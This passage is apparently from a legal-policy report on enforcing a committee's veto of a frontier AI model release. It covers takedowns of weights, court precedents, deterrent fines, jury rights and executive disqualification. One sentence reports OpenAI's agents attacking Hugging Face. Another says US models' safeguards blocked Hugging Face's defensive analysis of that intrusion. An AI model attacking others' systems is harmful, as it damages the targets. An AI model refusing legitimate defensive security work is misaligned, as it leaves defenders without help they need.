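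In September 2025 Microsoft disabled the code repository for VibeVoice, a speech model it had published the month before, after finding that people were using the model in ways the company hadn't intended. Users had already saved the code and weights, and they posted their own versions.

Of these developers, only Meta appears to have made much effort to remove other people's copies. The cases are therefore good evidence that deleting the original posting doesn't work, but weaker evidence about what a government could achieve by ordering every large website to remove copies. No government appears to have tried that with a frontier model. South Korea temporarily removed DeepSeek's chatbot from its app stores over claims that the company had sent user data to China without consent, according to SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*. Removing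 the app could deal with the data problem, but DeepSeek's published weights remained available.

### Removing the model from sharing sites

Most people get published models from a small number of large sites, so a few orders could cut off the easiest supply. Tse and colleagues see distribution platforms and the businesses that deploy models as the main points of control left after release. But an enforcer would have to coordinate the orders across several sites, and Perez found no full explanation of how to coordinate a stop in any of the instruments he surveyed. From January 2027, California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, forbids sharing sites from knowingly offering generative AI systems that lack the required labels for AI-made content, but that requirement has no bearing on whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

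The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, is a better model for a veto law. It covers intimate images, including AI-generated ones, posted without the consent of the person shown. Since May 2026, websites that host user posts have had 48 hours after a valid request to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The FTC enforces this duty, and a site isn't liable for removing lawful material in good faith.

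A similar rule for vetoed models would be easier to run. Sites have to deal with false claims about intimate images because anyone can send a request, but a veto statute could let only the named enforcer send notices. Each notice could include a hash of each file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Sharing sites already calculate hashes for large files, so they could find exact copies automatically within an hour or two. Forty-eight hours would be far too long for those copies, though it may be reasonable for altered versions that someone has to examine.

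Altered versions are harder to identify, because changing a single number in the file changes its hash. A site can instead compare the weights themselves, since light fine-tuning usually leaves most of them close to their original values. Tse and colleagues describe techniques for identifying a variant's base model, but people can defeat these with some effort. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that use restrictions on an original model often disappear when someone uploads a derivative. The duty should therefore cover derivatives, as the FRONTIER Act's orders do, and give uploaders a quick way to contest a false match.

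The removal duty could also hurt defenders more than attackers. A hospital's security team will obey the law and delete the model, while a criminal group will keep its copy. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyze the intrusion with leading US models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It used Z.AI's open model GLM-5.2 instead, SAN reports. That month more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, partly because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' (CBS News, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). Many of the signatories profit from open models, but they are right about defenders. The enforcer should be able to let approved security teams keep the model even after ordering public sites to remove it.

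### Licenses, commercial hosts and support

Revoking the model's license would achieve little. A developer that defies a veto chooses the license and could pick Apache, which grants permanent, irrevocable permission. GLM-5.2 was released under the similarly permissive MIT license, with no registration or limits on use. Even a revocable license may not bind someone who got the files secondhand and never agreed to its terms. US courts also haven't settled whether copyright protects weights, so the legal basis of Meta's takedown notices is uncertain.

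A permissive license is another obstacle to copyright takedowns, because the sender of a notice must state a good-faith belief that the copyright owner hasn't authorized the use. A developer that has licensed anyone to copy the model can't honestly state that, so a court couldn't simply order it to send notices like Meta's. A veto law would need its own type of notice, based on the veto instead of copyright.

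A ban on commercial hosting would do more than a ban on downloading, because few people can run a frontier model at home. A model of Kimi K3's size needs one or two servers with eight top-end AI chips each, which cost several hundred thousand dollars. Most users would pay a company to run the model. These companies are much easier to find than people who download files, and they would lose a legitimate business by breaking the law.

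Moonshot already restricts hosting for commercial reasons. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's license requires certain businesses that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, but exempts a company's internal use. In practice, a hosting ban would also miss private use. A criminal group could rent suitable servers for perhaps $50 an hour and run the model itself, and the cloud company might not know which model was on them. Compressed versions would also run on cheaper machines, usually with some loss of quality.

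Ending updates and technical support would inconvenience businesses that had planned to build on the model, but it wouldn't make existing copies less capable. It could also leave lawful users without security fixes. An order should bar the developer from improving the model's performance or helping customers install it, but still require the developer to publish warnings and fixes.

### When a court will still restrain public material

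A developer ordered to stop distributing the weights will argue that the order is futile because copies are already everywhere. Courts have disagreed about this argument, mostly because they were protecting different interests.

In *PJS v News Group Newspapers* (2016), a married celebrity wanted to keep an English tabloid from reporting his sexual encounters with other people. An American magazine and many websites had named him, and the Court of Appeal lifted its injunction. The UK Supreme Court restored it by four votes to one. The majority accepted that anyone curious could find his name, but held that front-page coverage would be a fresh intrusion on him and his children.

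The House of Lords had reached the opposite result in 1988 over *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright. The Lords refused to stop newspapers from reporting on the book because it was already on sale in the United States and elsewhere, so its contents were no longer secret. Although an injunction was no longer useful, they did make the *Sunday Times* hand over its profits from an extract it had printed just before the American publication.

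Two American courts disagreed about whether to restrict a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs after it had spread online. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, rejected the argument that an injunction was pointless because the program was all over the internet. He wrote that someone about to burn a pasture can't defend himself by pointing to a wildfire coming from another direction. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court overturned an injunction against posting the same program because it had spread so widely that it was probably no longer a trade secret.

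The difference arose because trade secret law protects information only while it is secret, whereas the federal statute in *Corley* forbade people to supply the program no matter how many others had done so. A veto statute should likewise make it unlawful to distribute vetoed weights even after they become public. It would also need to cover people with no connection to the developer, because a US injunction normally binds only the defendant and those who knowingly act with it. Extending the ban to them would raise the free-speech objections already described, probably in a stronger form, because some of them would be researchers.

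Weights fall between the two British cases. Each additional person with the model is another potential attacker, so further distribution can do new harm, as it could in *PJS*. But for a government or terrorist group that already has a copy, an order comes too late, as it did in *Spycatcher*. An enforcer asking for an order would do best to focus on keeping the model from people who don't have it yet.

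### What a late order is worth

Nobody appears to have measured how much misuse an order prevents once the weights are public. A rough calculation shows why that depends on who is likely to cause the harm.

Suppose 1,000 people would misuse the model if it stayed on the large sites and commercial hosts. Of these, 900 are casual users who wouldn't search for long, and 100 are determined. If an order requiring removal and banning hosting stopped 70 percent of the casual users and 5 percent of the determined ones, 635 people would never use the model. If everyone would have done the same damage, the order would prevent almost two-thirds of it. This might roughly describe a model vetoed because it makes convincing scams or fake intimate images.

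But if the 100 determined users would have caused 95 percent of the damage, the same order would prevent only about 8 percent of it. This example is more realistic for a model vetoed because it could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Preventing even 8 percent could justify the order's modest burden, but the order is nowhere near a substitute for preventing the release. An order issued two weeks later would prevent less damage in both examples, because more of the casual users would already have a copy.

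### Making the developer pay for defenses

Since the copies will remain in circulation, the most valuable order may be one that makes them less dangerous. If the committee vetoed the model for its hacking ability, the order could require the developer to run it on widely used software, find the flaws attackers would find, and report them to the people who can fix them. The developer has a head start because it already has the necessary computers and knows how to get the best results from the model. Any order restricting the developer's internal use of the model should therefore exempt this work.

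The developer should also warn those most at risk, such as software maintainers, hospitals and electricity companies, and give them the committee's findings in confidence. A public warning that describes exactly how the model can break into a system would help attackers who hadn't yet discovered the method.

US environmental law has a similar remedy. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the government can order a polluter to clean up a contaminated site, or do the work itself and charge the polluter. A polluter that refuses such an order without good reason can owe an extra penalty of up to three times the cost. A veto statute could let a regulator start the defensive work on the first day, without the developer's cooperation, and recover the money later. A $1 billion fund would equal about nine days of the hypothetical developer's revenue.

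Money helps only where a defense exists. Programmers can often fix a software flaw in days, although large organizations may take months to install the fix. Biological defenses are much slower, and new vaccines can take years. The developer could pay DNA suppliers to screen orders for dangerous sequences, a measure Tse and colleagues mention, but suppliers in other countries might not take part.

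### How many months the veto would have bought

A developer could argue that the release did less damage than described above, because another company would soon have published an equally capable model. Whether that is true depends on how far the best open models trail the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private.

The best figures on hacking ability come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the leading closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against computer networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier, but the institute treats this as weaker evidence because there were fewer simulations. The institute had measured a gap of six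 to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one index of general ability. It found that open models lagged by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, counting a model as caught up if the remaining difference could plausibly be statistical noise. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag was six months. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The gap appears to have widened slightly in general ability while narrowing in hacking, but the two organizations used such different methods that this contrast may not mean much.

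On these figures, an obeyed veto would have kept a typical frontier model's abilities out of public hands for about four to seven months. This supports the argument that the loss is temporary. If an open model of the same ability was going to arrive by the summer anyway, the January release in defiance of the veto only made the problem arrive sooner, and defenders would have had to prepare either way.

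But the figures probably understate how much time a veto would gain. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on the public tests used in its index, and that closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. More importantly, a committee would usually veto a model because it was unusually good at something dangerous, and rivals may need longer to match an unusual ability than an average one. In April 2026, AISI saw large jumps in hacking ability in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. A joint British and American assessment in July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that Kimi K3 still performed "significantly below" the newest closed models.

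The Decoder suggests that distillation may partly explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. If open developers train their models partly on closed models' answers, they probably learn least about subjects those models refuse to discuss. They could learn nothing directly from a vetoed model that nobody outside the company could use. Once the weights are published, anyone can run the model without refusals and train a successor on its answers, or start from the weights themselves. The release could therefore also make the next few generations of open models arrive sooner, and the developer's rivals would keep some of that gain after the original model became obsolete.

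A few months can also matter a great deal to defenders. AISI describes the lag as time for them to prepare with closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. In Case W, defenders lose that time on the first morning.

Even if an equally capable open model arrived on schedule, the early release would still have exposed the public to extra months of danger. In the earlier example, the committee estimated a 5 percent chance of catastrophe in the first year, spread evenly over the months. At that rate, publishing the model four to seven months early would add a risk of about 2 to 3 percent.

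## How large must a fine be to deter?

A fine can't undo a release, so it mainly has to change what executives decide beforehand. Economists usually analyze this with a model from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats an offender as someone who weighs the gain from breaking a law against the likely cost. Let G be the developer's gain from a defiant release, F the fine, and p the probability that the state both imposes the fine and collects it. The fine deters if pF is greater than G, which is the same as:

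F > G / p

If the developer would gain $100 million and has a 50 percent chance of ending up paying, the fine has to exceed $200 million.

With ordinary crimes, the probability of punishment, p, is low mostly because the police don't catch everyone. A frontier developer that announces its release can't hide it, but the state still has to prove that the developer released the vetoed model, defend the veto in court, and collect the money. If the state's chances of success at these steps are 95, 90 and 95 percent, p is about 0.81. If the developer has an even chance of getting the veto struck down, perhaps on free-speech grounds, p drops to about 0.45, and the fine has to be almost twice as large.

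The formula leaves out a lot that affects the decision to release. Executives may overestimate their chances in court, and some care more about being first than about money. They may also fear losing staff or government contracts, which could deter them without any fine. The formula is most useful for identifying fines that are clearly too small.

### Gain, harm and the difference between a price and a sanction

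A legislature can base the fine on the developer's gain or on the harm to everyone else. The law-and-economics scholars A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell generally prefer harm, divided by the probability that the developer is fined. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will release the model only if its own benefit is larger. In a 1994 article comparing the two methods, they also pointed out that if a court setting a gain-based fine underestimates the gain even slightly, the offender still profits from the violation, however much harm it does.

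Harm is a poor basis for setting the fine, though, because nobody can estimate it well before a catastrophe. Suppose the committee was right that the model had a 5 percent chance of causing one. If the catastrophe would cost $10 billion, the expected harm is $500 million, and at p = 0.8 the fine would be $625 million. If it would cost $100 billion, the fine would be $6.25 billion. A developer expecting to gain $1 billion would release the model if it faced the smaller fine and hold it back if it faced the larger one, even though the legislature created the committee so that developers wouldn't weigh their own gain against the harm.

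Robert Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) distinguishes a price, which someone pays to do a permitted thing, from a sanction, which someone suffers for doing a forbidden thing. Cooter argued that prices work better when officials can measure the harm but don't know how much of the activity society should want, and that sanctions work better when officials know what conduct they want but can't measure the harm of departing from it. A release veto fits the second description, so the fine should start from the developer's gain and add a wide margin for the errors that worried Polinsky and Shavell.

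A fine meant as a sanction can still become a price if it is small and predictable and the developer is allowed to carry on after paying. In case H, the state can prevent this by shutting down the service as well as fining the developer. In case W, the developer has everything it wanted by the first afternoon, so the fine has to be large enough to deter on its own.

### What current laws and bills would charge

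None of the main laws or bills specifically penalizes breaching a committee's veto. The table gives the maximum (or minimum) fine under each, and how long the hypothetical developer, with annual revenue of $40 billion, would take to earn that amount.

| Law or bill | Penalty for the company | Time to earn it | Would it cover a defiant release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Up to $1 million per violation | 13 minutes | If the developer's own published framework promises to obey the committee |
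| New York RAISE Act as amended, from 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | 13 minutes, then 39 | On the same condition |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | 13 minutes, then 39 | On the same condition |
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then up to 30% | 22 hours, then 2.7 days, for $1 billion of computing | If the release also created an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
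| FRONTIER Act, a bill | Up to $10 million a day for violating an emergency order; up to $1 million a day for breaking the developer's own framework | 2.2 hours, or 13 minutes, for each day | If the Commerce Secretary has issued an order, or the framework promises to obey the committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act, a bill | Up to $20 million a day | 4.4 hours for each day | If the Homeland Security Secretary has issued an order |
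| Hawley-Blumenthal evaluation bill | At least $1 million a day | 13 minutes for each day | If the developer also avoided the federal evaluation program |
| EU AI Act, Article 101, in force | Up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days | If the developer failed to reduce systemic risk or ignored a Commission measure |

The three state laws would apply to a vetoed release only if it broke the developer's own promises. SB 53's penalty section, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, lists a few violations, including failing to report an incident and failing to comply with the company's own safety framework. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* has nearly the same list, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 (National Law Review,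 2026). In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

A developer planning to defy its committee could therefore rewrite its framework first. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that amended the RAISE Act, a developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could delete the promise, release the model the next day, and publish the justification a few weeks later. A veto statute would have to make the release unlawful whatever the framework says.

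SB 1047 had a better starting point because its penalty grew with the size of the training run. Pillsbury reports rates of 10 percent of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for any later one. CIO Dive adds that the 10 percent applied where the violation resulted in an imminent risk to public safety. But training cost is a weak guide to what a release is worth, since a model that costs $1 billion to train may earn that much in two weeks.

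The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would forbid companies to deploy advanced AI systems unless they take part in a testing program at the US Department of Energy. Unusually, its penalty of $1 million a day is a minimum, so a court could impose much more. However, a developer that cooperated with the federal testers and then defied its own committee wouldn't have violated the act.

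Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, or that ignores a request to withdraw the model. The limit on these fines is lower than the 7 percent of worldwide revenue that the act sets for companies that use AI in ways it bans outright, such as certain kinds of manipulation. The lower limit applies even if the model is more dangerous than any of the banned uses.

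Legislators have tended to lower these figures as bills move toward passage. SB 53's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York cut the RAISE Act's maximums by 90 percent after the legislature had passed it, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. At the signing of the Illinois law, the state's attorney general, Kwame Raoul, said "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", as Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports.

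The total could be much larger if a court counted many violations. California's general law on unfair competition allows up to $2,500 per violation, and judges can count each affected customer or each misleading statement. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. If a California statute made it unlawful to release a vetoed model, the attorney general might argue that each of a million subscriptions to the model was a separate violation, for a maximum of $2.5 billion. The developer would argue that releasing one model once was a single violation. The legislature could settle this with one sentence in the statute on how to count violations.

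### A worked example

Suppose that the vetoed model adds 10 percent to the hypothetical developer's revenue of about $110 million a day, and that the developer keeps it on sale for 120 days. The gain is then:

G = 0.10 × $110 million × 120 ≈ $1.3 billion

If the probability of being fined is 0.8, the fine has to exceed about $1.6 billion, or 4.1 percent of annual revenue, to deter the developer. The EU's limit of 3 percent is $1.2 billion, so the developer would gain slightly more from the release than it paid, even if it were certain to pay the maximum.

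The FRONTIER Act has a similar problem, because its maximum civil penalty of $10 million a day is less than the extra revenue of $11 million a day. A developer could defy an emergency order, pay the full penalty and still be $1 million a day better off. The Attorney General could try to raise the total by seeking a separate penalty from each affiliate that took part, since the bill applies to every "person bound" by the order. The AI Kill Switch Act's penalty of $20 million a day would deter this developer at p = 0.8, when the expected penalty is $16 million a day, but it would not deter a developer with twice the revenue.

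These results depend heavily on the assumptions:

| Extra revenue from the release | Gain | Fine needed at p = 0.8 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for 2 days | $22 million | $27 million (0.07% of annual revenue) | $44 million (0.1%) | $110 million (0.3%) |
| 10% for 30 days | $330 million | $410 million (1%) | $660 million (1.6%) | $1.6 billion (4.1%) |
| 10% for 120 days | $1.3 billion | $1.6 billion (4.1%) | $2.6 billion (6.6%) | $6.6 billion (16%) |
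| 10% for 2 years | $8 billion | $10 billion (25%) | $16 billion (40%) | $40 billion (100%) |

The first row roughly describes case H if a court orders the model offline on the second day. When the order comes that fast, a much smaller fine can deter, because the developer has little to gain by shipping. A legislature unwilling to threaten billion-dollar fines could get much of the same effect from a good emergency procedure.

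The last row might apply if the release wins customers who stay for two years, even after the developer switches them to another model. Companies that build software around a model may not want to rebuild it when a rival catches up. This is the part of the gain a court is most likely to underestimate, because it depends on what customers would have done if the developer had obeyed the veto.

A higher valuation could increase the gain further. If investors value the developer at $800 billion, a release that raises its value by 1 percent is worth $8 billion to its owners. This overlaps with the extra revenue, because investors are paying for sales they expect later, so a court shouldn't add the two together. Still, a fine based on four months of sales could be too small by a factor of six. A private company might also use the higher valuation to raise money before anyone has calculated the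 fine.

Revenue overstates profit because serving a frontier model uses expensive chips and electricity. If those costs took half the extra revenue, the gain over 120 days would be about $660 million, and a fine of $820 million would be enough at p = 0.8. Executives at some companies probably care more about profit and at others more about growth, and companies competing for market share may accept losses for years.

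In case W, the developer earns little directly from the weights it gives away. It gains by attracting engineers, selling services around the model, and forcing rivals to cut their prices. A daily penalty works very badly here because a developer that takes its posting down on the first afternoon may have committed only one day's violation. Under the FRONTIER Act's figures, it would then owe $10 million for the most irreversible kind of release. A statute needs a large fixed penalty for publishing the weights, plus a daily penalty for keeping them up.

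A fine also deters less the later it is paid. If the developer discounts future money at 10 percent a year and doesn't pay for three years, a fine of $1.64 billion costs it only about $1.23 billion in today's terms, which is less than its gain. To make up for the delay, the fine would have to be about $2.2 billion, or 5.5 percent of revenue.

Finally, F is the fine the developer expects, which may be well below the legal maximum. The best evidence that a company might go ahead even when the maximum is high comes from a merger.

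### Illumina and Grail

Illumina, a California company that makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed in September 2020 to buy Grail, which was developing a blood test for early signs of cancer. Under EU merger law, companies may not complete a merger under European Commission review until the Commission gives permission. This rule is called the standstill obligation, and breaking it is called gun-jumping. Grail had no sales in Europe and the deal fell below the EU's usual revenue thresholds, but the Commission took the case in April 2021 after France and several other countries asked it to.

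Illumina closed the $8 billion deal in August 2021, while the Commission was still investigating. In October the Commission ordered the two companies to stay separate, which JD Supra describes as its first use of interim measures in a gun-jumping case. It prohibited the merger on 6 September 2022, according to Cuatrecasas' *Illumina/Grail*.

On 12 July 2023, the Commission fined Illumina €432 million. Davis Polk's *European Commission imposes highest ever gun-jumping fine* (2023) says this was 10 percent of Illumina's worldwide revenue, the legal maximum. The previous record was a €124.5 million fine on the telecoms company Altice, which Law360's *EU Illumina Grail Fine Cools Cos.' Merger Control Approach* puts at roughly 1 percent of Altice's revenue. The Commission also fined Grail a symbolic €1,000, its first such fine on a company being bought.

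The Commission found that the breach was deliberate, and that Illumina had "strategically weighed up" the risk of the fine against the $300 million fee it would owe if the deal collapsed. According to MedTech Dive, the Commission said Illumina had also considered the profits it could make by closing early, even if it later had to sell Grail. This reasoning is close to Becker's model.

MD+DI's *EU Fines Illumina Record $476 Million for Gun-Jumping Grail Deal* puts the fine at about $476 million. Even without counting any profit from owning Grail, Illumina could therefore expect completing the deal to cost less than paying the fee for abandoning it, as long as it thought the chance of the maximum fine was below 63 percent. Illumina had good reasons to think the chance was lower, because the Commission had never fined anyone so much for completing a deal before approval, and Illumina argued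 that the Commission had no power to review the deal.

On 3 September 2024, the EU's Court of Justice agreed with Illumina that the Commission couldn't accept a merger referral from national authorities that had no power to review the merger under their own laws. The rule Illumina was accused of intentionally breaking had therefore never applied to it. Within days, the Commission withdrew its decisions in the case, including the record fine.

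Illumina didn't profit from the deal overall. It wrote down Grail's value by about $3.9 billion in 2022, US authorities ordered it to give the company up, and it spun Grail off in June 2024. But those losses had little to do with the EU fine. No court tested the Commission's accusation about Illumina's motives, because the case ended over jurisdiction.

For a release veto, jurisdiction matters at least as much as the size of the fine, because a developer with a respectable argument that the veto is invalid will discount even a fine of 10 percent of revenue. Illumina and Grail remained separate companies while they fought the Commission, so Illumina could still undo the merger three years later. A developer that published weights on the same legal theory could not reverse the release.

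### Developers that can't or won't pay

A fine can't take more than a company has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell showed that people who are judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause, have too little reason to be careful. Suppose a startup has $300 million in assets and expects a defiant release to add $500 million to its value. It would then be worth $800 million, so even a $2 billion fine could take only $800 million. If it has a 50 percent chance of having to pay, it expects to lose at most $400 million, which is less than the $500 million it expects to gain, so no fine is large enough to deter it.

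A startup that will run out of cash without a successful launch is even harder to deter, because it goes bankrupt if it obeys the veto. If it releases the model and the state fines it, it also goes bankrupt, but it has some chance of attracting a buyer first.

Large developers can have the same problem, because a company with high revenue may still have few assets. It might rent its chips, owe billions for data centers, and own little apart from its models, one of which it has just given away in case W. Bankruptcy law can make collection harder still. When a US company goes into liquidation, federal law puts fines behind the ordinary claims of lenders and suppliers, unless the fine compensates the government for an actual loss.

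Fining the release itself reduces the risk that the developer can't pay. After a catastrophe, victims' claims could far exceed the developer's assets, but on the day of the release the developer can still pay. A bond posted before release would be safer, because the state would already hold the money.

A rich developer could make itself judgment-proof by putting the model in a subsidiary. If the subsidiary's yearly revenue is $100 million, 3 percent is only $3 million, so the EU AI Act's €15 million alternative would apply instead. Three percent of a parent's $40 billion revenue would be $1.2 billion. EU merger law refers to the companies' "aggregated turnover" (Diagnostics World, 2023), and EU courts often treat a parent and a subsidiary it controls as one business. But Article 101 of the AI Act refers only to the provider's own worldwide turnover, so a developer could dispute whether its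 parent's revenue counts.

US law is more protective of parent companies. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about a polluted chemical plant, the Supreme Court held that a parent isn't liable merely because it owns and controls a subsidiary. The government had to show that the parent itself ran the plant or had abused the separation between the companies. A veto statute should therefore expressly make the parent liable and base the fine on the whole group's worldwide revenue.

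The U.S. House of Representatives bill partly does this. Its emergency orders bind affiliates, and its minimum size for a regulated developer counts affiliates' revenue. But the bill treats a company as a large frontier developer only if the company and its affiliates have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so some of the startups least able to pay would escape several of its duties. Emergency orders also apply to smaller frontier developers.

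### Taking the profit and keeping the fine on the developer

A court could order the developer to hand over what it earned, which avoids guessing the gain in advance. This remedy, disgorgement, can't deter on its own unless the state always wins. At p = 0.8, the developer still expects to keep a fifth of its gain, because it gives up the gain only when it loses. Disgorgement has to be combined with a fine or set at a multiple of the gain.

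Under federal criminal law, a court can generally fine a convicted company up to twice its gain from the offense, even if the statute sets a lower maximum, unless calculating the gain would make sentencing too complicated. A company that willfully violates the FRONTIER Act might therefore face a criminal fine above the Act's $1 million maximum. A fine of twice the gain deters when p, the probability of being fined, is above 0.5.

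For civil cases, the legislature should explicitly authorize disgorgement. The Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that a power to seek injunctions didn't let the FTC recover money. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the Court allowed the Securities and Exchange Commission to seek disgorgement, but only of net profits, and said the money should generally go to victims. A defiant release may have no identifiable victims at first, so the statute should also direct where the money goes. The money could fund the defensive work that published weights make necessary.

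Calculating the profit would take expert witnesses and a lot of time. The developer would argue that most customers would have bought its previous model anyway, and only the developer would have the data to prove it. A sensible statute could put the burden of proof on the developer and set the maximum fine at 10 percent of the group's worldwide revenue or three times the gain, whichever is higher. In the 120-day example, both amounts come to about $4 billion, which is enough to deter the developer even if the state had only a one-in-three chance of collecting.

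A fine deters less if an insurer pays it. The developer then risks only its deductible and a higher premium, and the insurer has no say in the release. California already forbids insurers to cover deliberate wrongdoing, and also bars them from paying penalties that the attorney general wins under the unfair-competition law. Companies elsewhere have bought policies in places such as Bermuda to cover punitive damages that their home state wouldn't let an insurer pay. A ban on insuring these fines should therefore apply to the developer, wherever it buys the policy.

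Few insurers would cover a $1.6 billion fine for a deliberate breach. An investor or cloud partner is more likely to promise to help pay, and a partner that earns money whenever customers use the model might have reason to agree. The ban on insuring the fine should cover those promises too, or the partner should owe a fine of its own. Tax deductions are less of a worry, because US law generally doesn't let companies deduct fines paid to a government for breaking the law. If it did, taxpayers would bear about a fifth of the cost.

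### The right to a jury

An agency could impose a fine faster than a court, but the US Constitution limits how it can do so. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in most federal civil cases of the kind common-law courts used to hear. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission couldn't use in-house judges to impose civil penalties for securities fraud. The Court's main reason was that civil penalties are a form of punishment, which was traditionally a matter for courts with juries. It also compared the charge to common-law fraud.

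If an agency fined a developer for releasing a vetoed model, the developer would rely on *Jarkesy* to challenge the fine. The agency could reply that defying a safety committee does not resemble any old common-law claim, and that the Court has sometimes let agencies decide cases involving entirely new statutory duties. But after *Jarkesy*, a legislature would take a large risk by relying on that exception.

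The Supreme Court approved a safer route in June 2026. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint to pay penalties of roughly $12 million to $80 million each for failing to protect customers' location data. The companies paid under protest and sued. One appeals court ruled for AT&T, and two others upheld the penalties against the rest. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Court upheld the system 8–1 because the FCC's orders aren't binding. A company can refuse to pay, and the Justice Department then has five years to sue. It must prove the whole case again to a jury that gives no weight to the FCC's findings.

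The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* (2026) notes that the Court relied partly on the communications statute's explicit right to a jury. A veto law that lets an agency assess fines should include the same right. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also impose no penalties for nonpayment, charge no interest before the court decides, and stop agencies from using an unpaid order against the company in other matters.

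All of that makes a fine easier to defend but weaker as a deterrent. A developer that understands the ruling won't pay until it has to. It can keep its gain for years without paying interest, and the Justice Department may never sue. Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented, would have returned the companies' money because they had believed in good faith that they had to pay, a mistake other companies are unlikely to make after the ruling. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) reports that the majority didn't decide whether the companies were due a refund.

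Having the attorney general sue from the start, as the FRONTIER Act provides for its penalties, would be simpler, avoid the *Jarkesy* problem and remove one stage of delay. Congress could also let the agency bring its own cases, so that enforcement doesn't depend on the Justice Department's priorities. The Seventh Amendment doesn't bind state courts, though most state constitutions have jury rights of their own. Illinois lets an agency fine developers $1,000 a day, after a hearing, for not filing a required disclosure statement, but leaves the larger penalties to the courts.

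Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), the jury would decide whether the developer broke the law, and Congress could let the judge set the amount. The developer could then argue that a fine of billions violates the Eighth Amendment, which forbids excessive fines. The Supreme Court asks whether a penalty is "grossly disproportional" to the offense. If the release hasn't hurt anyone, the government could much more easily defend a fine based on the developer's gain than one based on a hypothetical catastrophe.

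A jury trial on the fine doesn't have to delay an order to withdraw the model, because judges decide on injunctions without a jury. In case H, the state can therefore stop the gain from growing before the fine is decided, and daily fines for disobeying the order would be added to that fine. In case W, the developer keeps its gain until the trial and any appeals are over, so lawmakers should assume a long delay when they set the fine.

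## Can the executives responsible be barred or prosecuted?

Under current law, an executive who releases a model over a safety committee's veto probably risks neither prison nor a ban from running companies, unless the release also breaks another law. A legislature could authorize both penalties. Authorities have used both in other industries against people who went ahead without permission, though seldom against the person at the top.

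The main reason to punish executives personally is that a fine on the company falls mostly on other shareholders, while an executive can't pass a prison sentence on to them. Suppose the release earns the developer $1.3 billion and the state fines it $2 billion, so the company loses $700 million overall. An executive who owns 0.1 percent of the company bears $700,000 of that loss. If launching on time earns her a $5 million bonus, she is still $4.3 million better off.

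US officials made a similar argument about drug and device companies, which had paid billions of dollars in fines for promoting products for unapproved uses but kept doing it. According to *Bad to the bone* (Kimes, 2012), government lawyers thought companies had come to see the fines as a cost of doing business. The law firm Holland & Knight (2011) reported that senior officials had been saying for a few years that they wanted to convict officers and not just companies.

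### Barring someone from running companies

Officer disqualification bars a person from managing or directing companies for a period. Britain has a general disqualification law, the *Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986*. In the United States, agencies including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the federal banking regulators have narrower powers, which apply to particular kinds of company.

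| Order | Grounds | Length | Who decides | Penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK disqualification for unfitness | Conduct as a director that makes the person unfit to manage a company | Up to 15 years | A court, when a government minister applies | Up to 2 years in prison, and personal liability for the company's debts |
| UK competition disqualification | The company broke competition law, and the director's conduct makes them unfit | Up to 15 years | A court, when the competition authority or another regulator applies | The same |
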